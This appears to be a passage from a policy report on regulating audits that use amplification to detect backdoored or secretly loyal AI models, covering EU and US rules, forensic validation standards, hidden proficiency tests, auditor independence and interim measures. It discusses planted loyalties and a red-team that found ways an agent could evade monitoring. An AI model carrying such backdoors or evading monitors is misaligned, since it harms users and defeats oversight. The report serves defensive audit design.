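Developers can sign a voluntary EU Code of Practice that explains in more detail how to evaluate their models. The Code's safety chapter (text published by the Future of Life Institute) requires evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. For an LDA audit, this would mean ruling out other causes of the amplified text, showing that the result holds outside the test conditions, and letting another team repeat the work. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may help with all three.

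Evaluators must have adequate access to the model, including its logits and activations where appropriate, and to relevant training data. The Code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Signatories must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find anyone suitable. Signatories may not store or analyse an evaluator's test prompts and results without permission, which would help an auditor keep its prompts secret. A separate security measure calls for checking training data for signs of tampering.

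The Code's instructions on eliciting behaviour require evaluators to minimise the risk of missing what a model can do, but they don't address the opposite risk, that a strong method will produce behaviour the model would hardly ever show. The Code's general requirement of internal validity should cover this risk, but a standard for amplification should also require a measured false positive rate.

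### Procurement, export controls and testing in the United States

American purchasing rules already require stronger evidence for more lasting measures. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an agency can suspend a contractor on "adequate evidence" while it investigates, but to debar the contractor for a fixed period, it must generally show that the misconduct more likely than not occurred. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 fits tampering more closely, because the supply-chain risks it covers include sabotage and maliciously added functions. Before the government excludes a product under this law, the supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond, though officials can withhold sensitive evidence.

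Export controls can rest on suspicion of future harm. Officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a foreign organisation threatens American security or foreign policy before they add it to the Entity List, which restricts exports to it. They don't have to prove that the organisation tampered with anything. The Commerce Department has also used export controls against an American developer. On 12 June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis of federal controls on AI models.

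An executive order that same month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell what evidence of hidden behaviour, if any, would lead the government to seek a delay.

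### A standard that every report could meet

Publishing a standard is not enough if auditors can meet it without doing the work. ASB 018 is the American standard for validating software that interprets DNA mixtures. Jin and colleagues checked five laboratory reports on the program STRmix, totaling more than 280 pages, against it. They found that all five could count as compliant, even though each fell short of the standard's aims.

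The study deliberately used the most permissive reading of each requirement. Three of the reports predate the standard, and only one claims to comply with it. The study therefore shows what the standard allows, not how a strict inspector would apply it. Such a permissive standard is still a serious problem, because a judge in *US v Anderson* counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results.

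The table pairs the main drafting faults with proposed requirements for AI audits.

| Fault in ASB 018 | What a report could do | Proposed requirement for AI audits |
|---|---|---|
| It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" some wrong inputs | Measure the software's errors without including the analyst's | Measure error rates for the whole audit, including the choice of prompts and α and the judge's decisions |
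| It does not require a pass mark | Describe false positives of up to 1.3% and false negatives of up to 16% as expected | Set acceptable error rates before testing |
| It requires "sufficient" tests without defining the word | Test the consistency of four-person results on one sample | Set a minimum number of clean and tampered models |
| It does not require laboratories to set limits on use | Record errors and advise caution | Publish an operational range and make no accusations outside it |
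| It often does not name who must do the work | Rely on tests that the software's developer may have run | Have the auditing firm do its own internal validation |
| It encourages useful records but does not require them | Describe the samples only as "varying" | Give reviewers every test model, prompt and result |

The first fault appeared in tests of STRmix, which needs an analyst to estimate how many people contributed to a sample. In one New York study, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Two other laboratories ran their main accuracy tests with the true number, which an analyst in a real case wouldn't know. An AI firm would make the same mistake if it validated LDA at the α that worked best on known backdoors, then let its staff choose α in each new case.

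Standards still need some flexibility, because AI methods change too quickly to fix one value of α. Jin and colleagues suggest a useful compromise in which a standard can let laboratories choose a threshold but require them to specify it in a form that others can check. They also recommend involving people who don't run the tests, such as defence lawyers. A committee writing an AI standard should include experts who work for accused suppliers, since they have the strongest reason to look for loopholes.

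### Accreditation and hidden test cases

Accreditation means that an outside body inspects a laboratory and confirms it is competent to perform particular tests. Forensic laboratories commonly seek it under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard. No accreditation scheme appears to exist for amplification-based AI audits. If one is created, each certificate should name the methods and kinds of model it covers, so that a firm accredited for small English-language chat models can't cite its certificate to support an accusation about a large coding model.

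An inspector can check auditors' records and procedures but may not discover whether they reach the right answers. Proficiency tests check this by giving auditors cases whose answers the organiser knows. Staff may take more care if they know they are being tested, so some cases should be disguised as ordinary work. The Houston Forensic Science Center has used such hidden cases for years.

To test AI auditors, an accreditation body could pose as a hospital and submit models with a complaint that they favour a drug company. Some of the models would have a planted loyalty to the company. Others would have an odd habit but no planted loyalty, so the complaint would be false. The body should build new models for each round, since auditors might recognise public ones such as those in AuditBench.

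These tests can expose a bad firm but can't show that a firm's error rate is low. A firm that correctly clears all 20 hidden clean models could still have a false positive rate of up to about 14%. If 20 firms together correctly cleared 400 such models, their average false positive rate would probably be below 0.75%, but one firm could still be much worse than the rest.

### Who chooses and controls the auditor?

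Even a competent auditor may have a reason to favour one side. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI developer. It must also consider contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object if it thinks the expert lacks independence.

Strictly independent experts may be hard to find. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the outside groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire published the first LDA experiments, but the Commission would have to weigh its agreement with OpenAI before appointing it. The rules don't automatically exclude an expert with such a tie. The Commission could reasonably ask Goodfire to explain how LDA works but choose someone else to judge an OpenAI model.

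Embedded evaluators have access that outside auditors usually lack. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to that of its employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four evaluator groups publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

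Such access can produce unwelcome findings. In October 2026, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that two researchers with deep access had tested OpenAI's system for three weeks and found several ways an AI agent could avoid monitoring. An accusation of tampering would be a harder test of such access, because the company might be the accused.

An auditor should therefore agree on stricter terms before starting. The company could redact a secret prompt or part of its training data, but not the conclusion or the number of clean models that the method flagged. The report should mark every redaction, and a neutral person should check that none changes the report's meaning. Any publication delay should have a fixed end date. Regulators could also assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund that all large developers contribute to, so that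 no auditor depends on the accused company for its next contract.

### From private notice to public correction

No law prescribes a full procedure for accusations based on amplification. The sequence proposed here would take about a month in a straightforward case.

The regulator should first record digital fingerprints of the model's files, because a guilty supplier could destroy evidence once notified. It should then notify the supplier privately, specifying the alleged behaviour and including the prompts, α, the reference model and the results on clean models. At the same time, it should order the supplier to preserve its training data, checkpoints and access logs.

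A second team should then try to replicate the finding without help from the first. If the second team fails, the regulator should normally end the matter privately and record the failure. If it succeeds, the regulator should give the supplier at least 10 working days, the EU's usual minimum, to reply. The supplier might show that a suspicious name came from a harmless training file, or that its other models favour the same politician. The regulator should include this reply with any finding it publishes.

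A regulator's public statements should follow the five claims in an accusation of tampering. After replication, the regulator could announce that two teams found an unusual preference when they amplified the model. If the preference also appears without amplification, the regulator could report how often. It should not use the word "tampering" until training records or similar evidence show that someone planted the behaviour deliberately. It should name a person or company only if it has evidence of who did it.

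If the accusation proves wrong, the regulator should publish a correction as prominently as the original announcement, explain the mistake and notify the model's customers. Deleting the accusation, as happened on GitHub with the one against Huawei, leaves readers unsure whether it was false. The auditing firm should also add the case to its count of false positives.

EU law only partly provides for correction. The Commission must formally close proceedings against a model's developer if it finds no grounds for a fine, but the implementing rules don't require it to publish that decision. The Digital Omnibus appears to require publication when the AI Office clears an AI system. The Commission should also publish its decisions to close proceedings over models whenever the suspicion has become public.

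### When a month is too long

A regulator that waits for certainty might act only after the damage is done. A tampered coding model could insert security flaws every day, and a model with a secret loyalty could influence the training of its successor before the supplier replies.

Temporary measures can answer much of this objection. The Commission can order them before opening formal proceedings if there is an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, and it can keep a model off the market in the meantime. In urgent cases, EU product law also lets an authority act before hearing the company, if it then does so as soon as possible and promptly reviews the measure.

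Narrow measures are easier to justify early because they do less harm if the suspicion is wrong. Suppose the regulator only stops the model from training other models, which does 1 unit of harm if the suspicion is wrong and prevents 40 units if it is right. The threshold for acting then falls to about 2.4%. The example audit's result of just under 3% is just high enough to justify this restriction, but not a full pause. For a coding model, the supplier could instead have people review all its code, or return to an earlier version.

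A reversible measure can still do lasting harm. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 19 days, long enough for some customers to switch to a competitor. The Commission's rules set no time limit on interim measures. A sensible limit would be 14 days, extendable only if a second team has replicated the finding and the supplier has had a chance to respond. While the measure is in force, the regulator should describe it publicly as a precaution, because it can lift a restriction more easily than it can repair a supplier's reputation.
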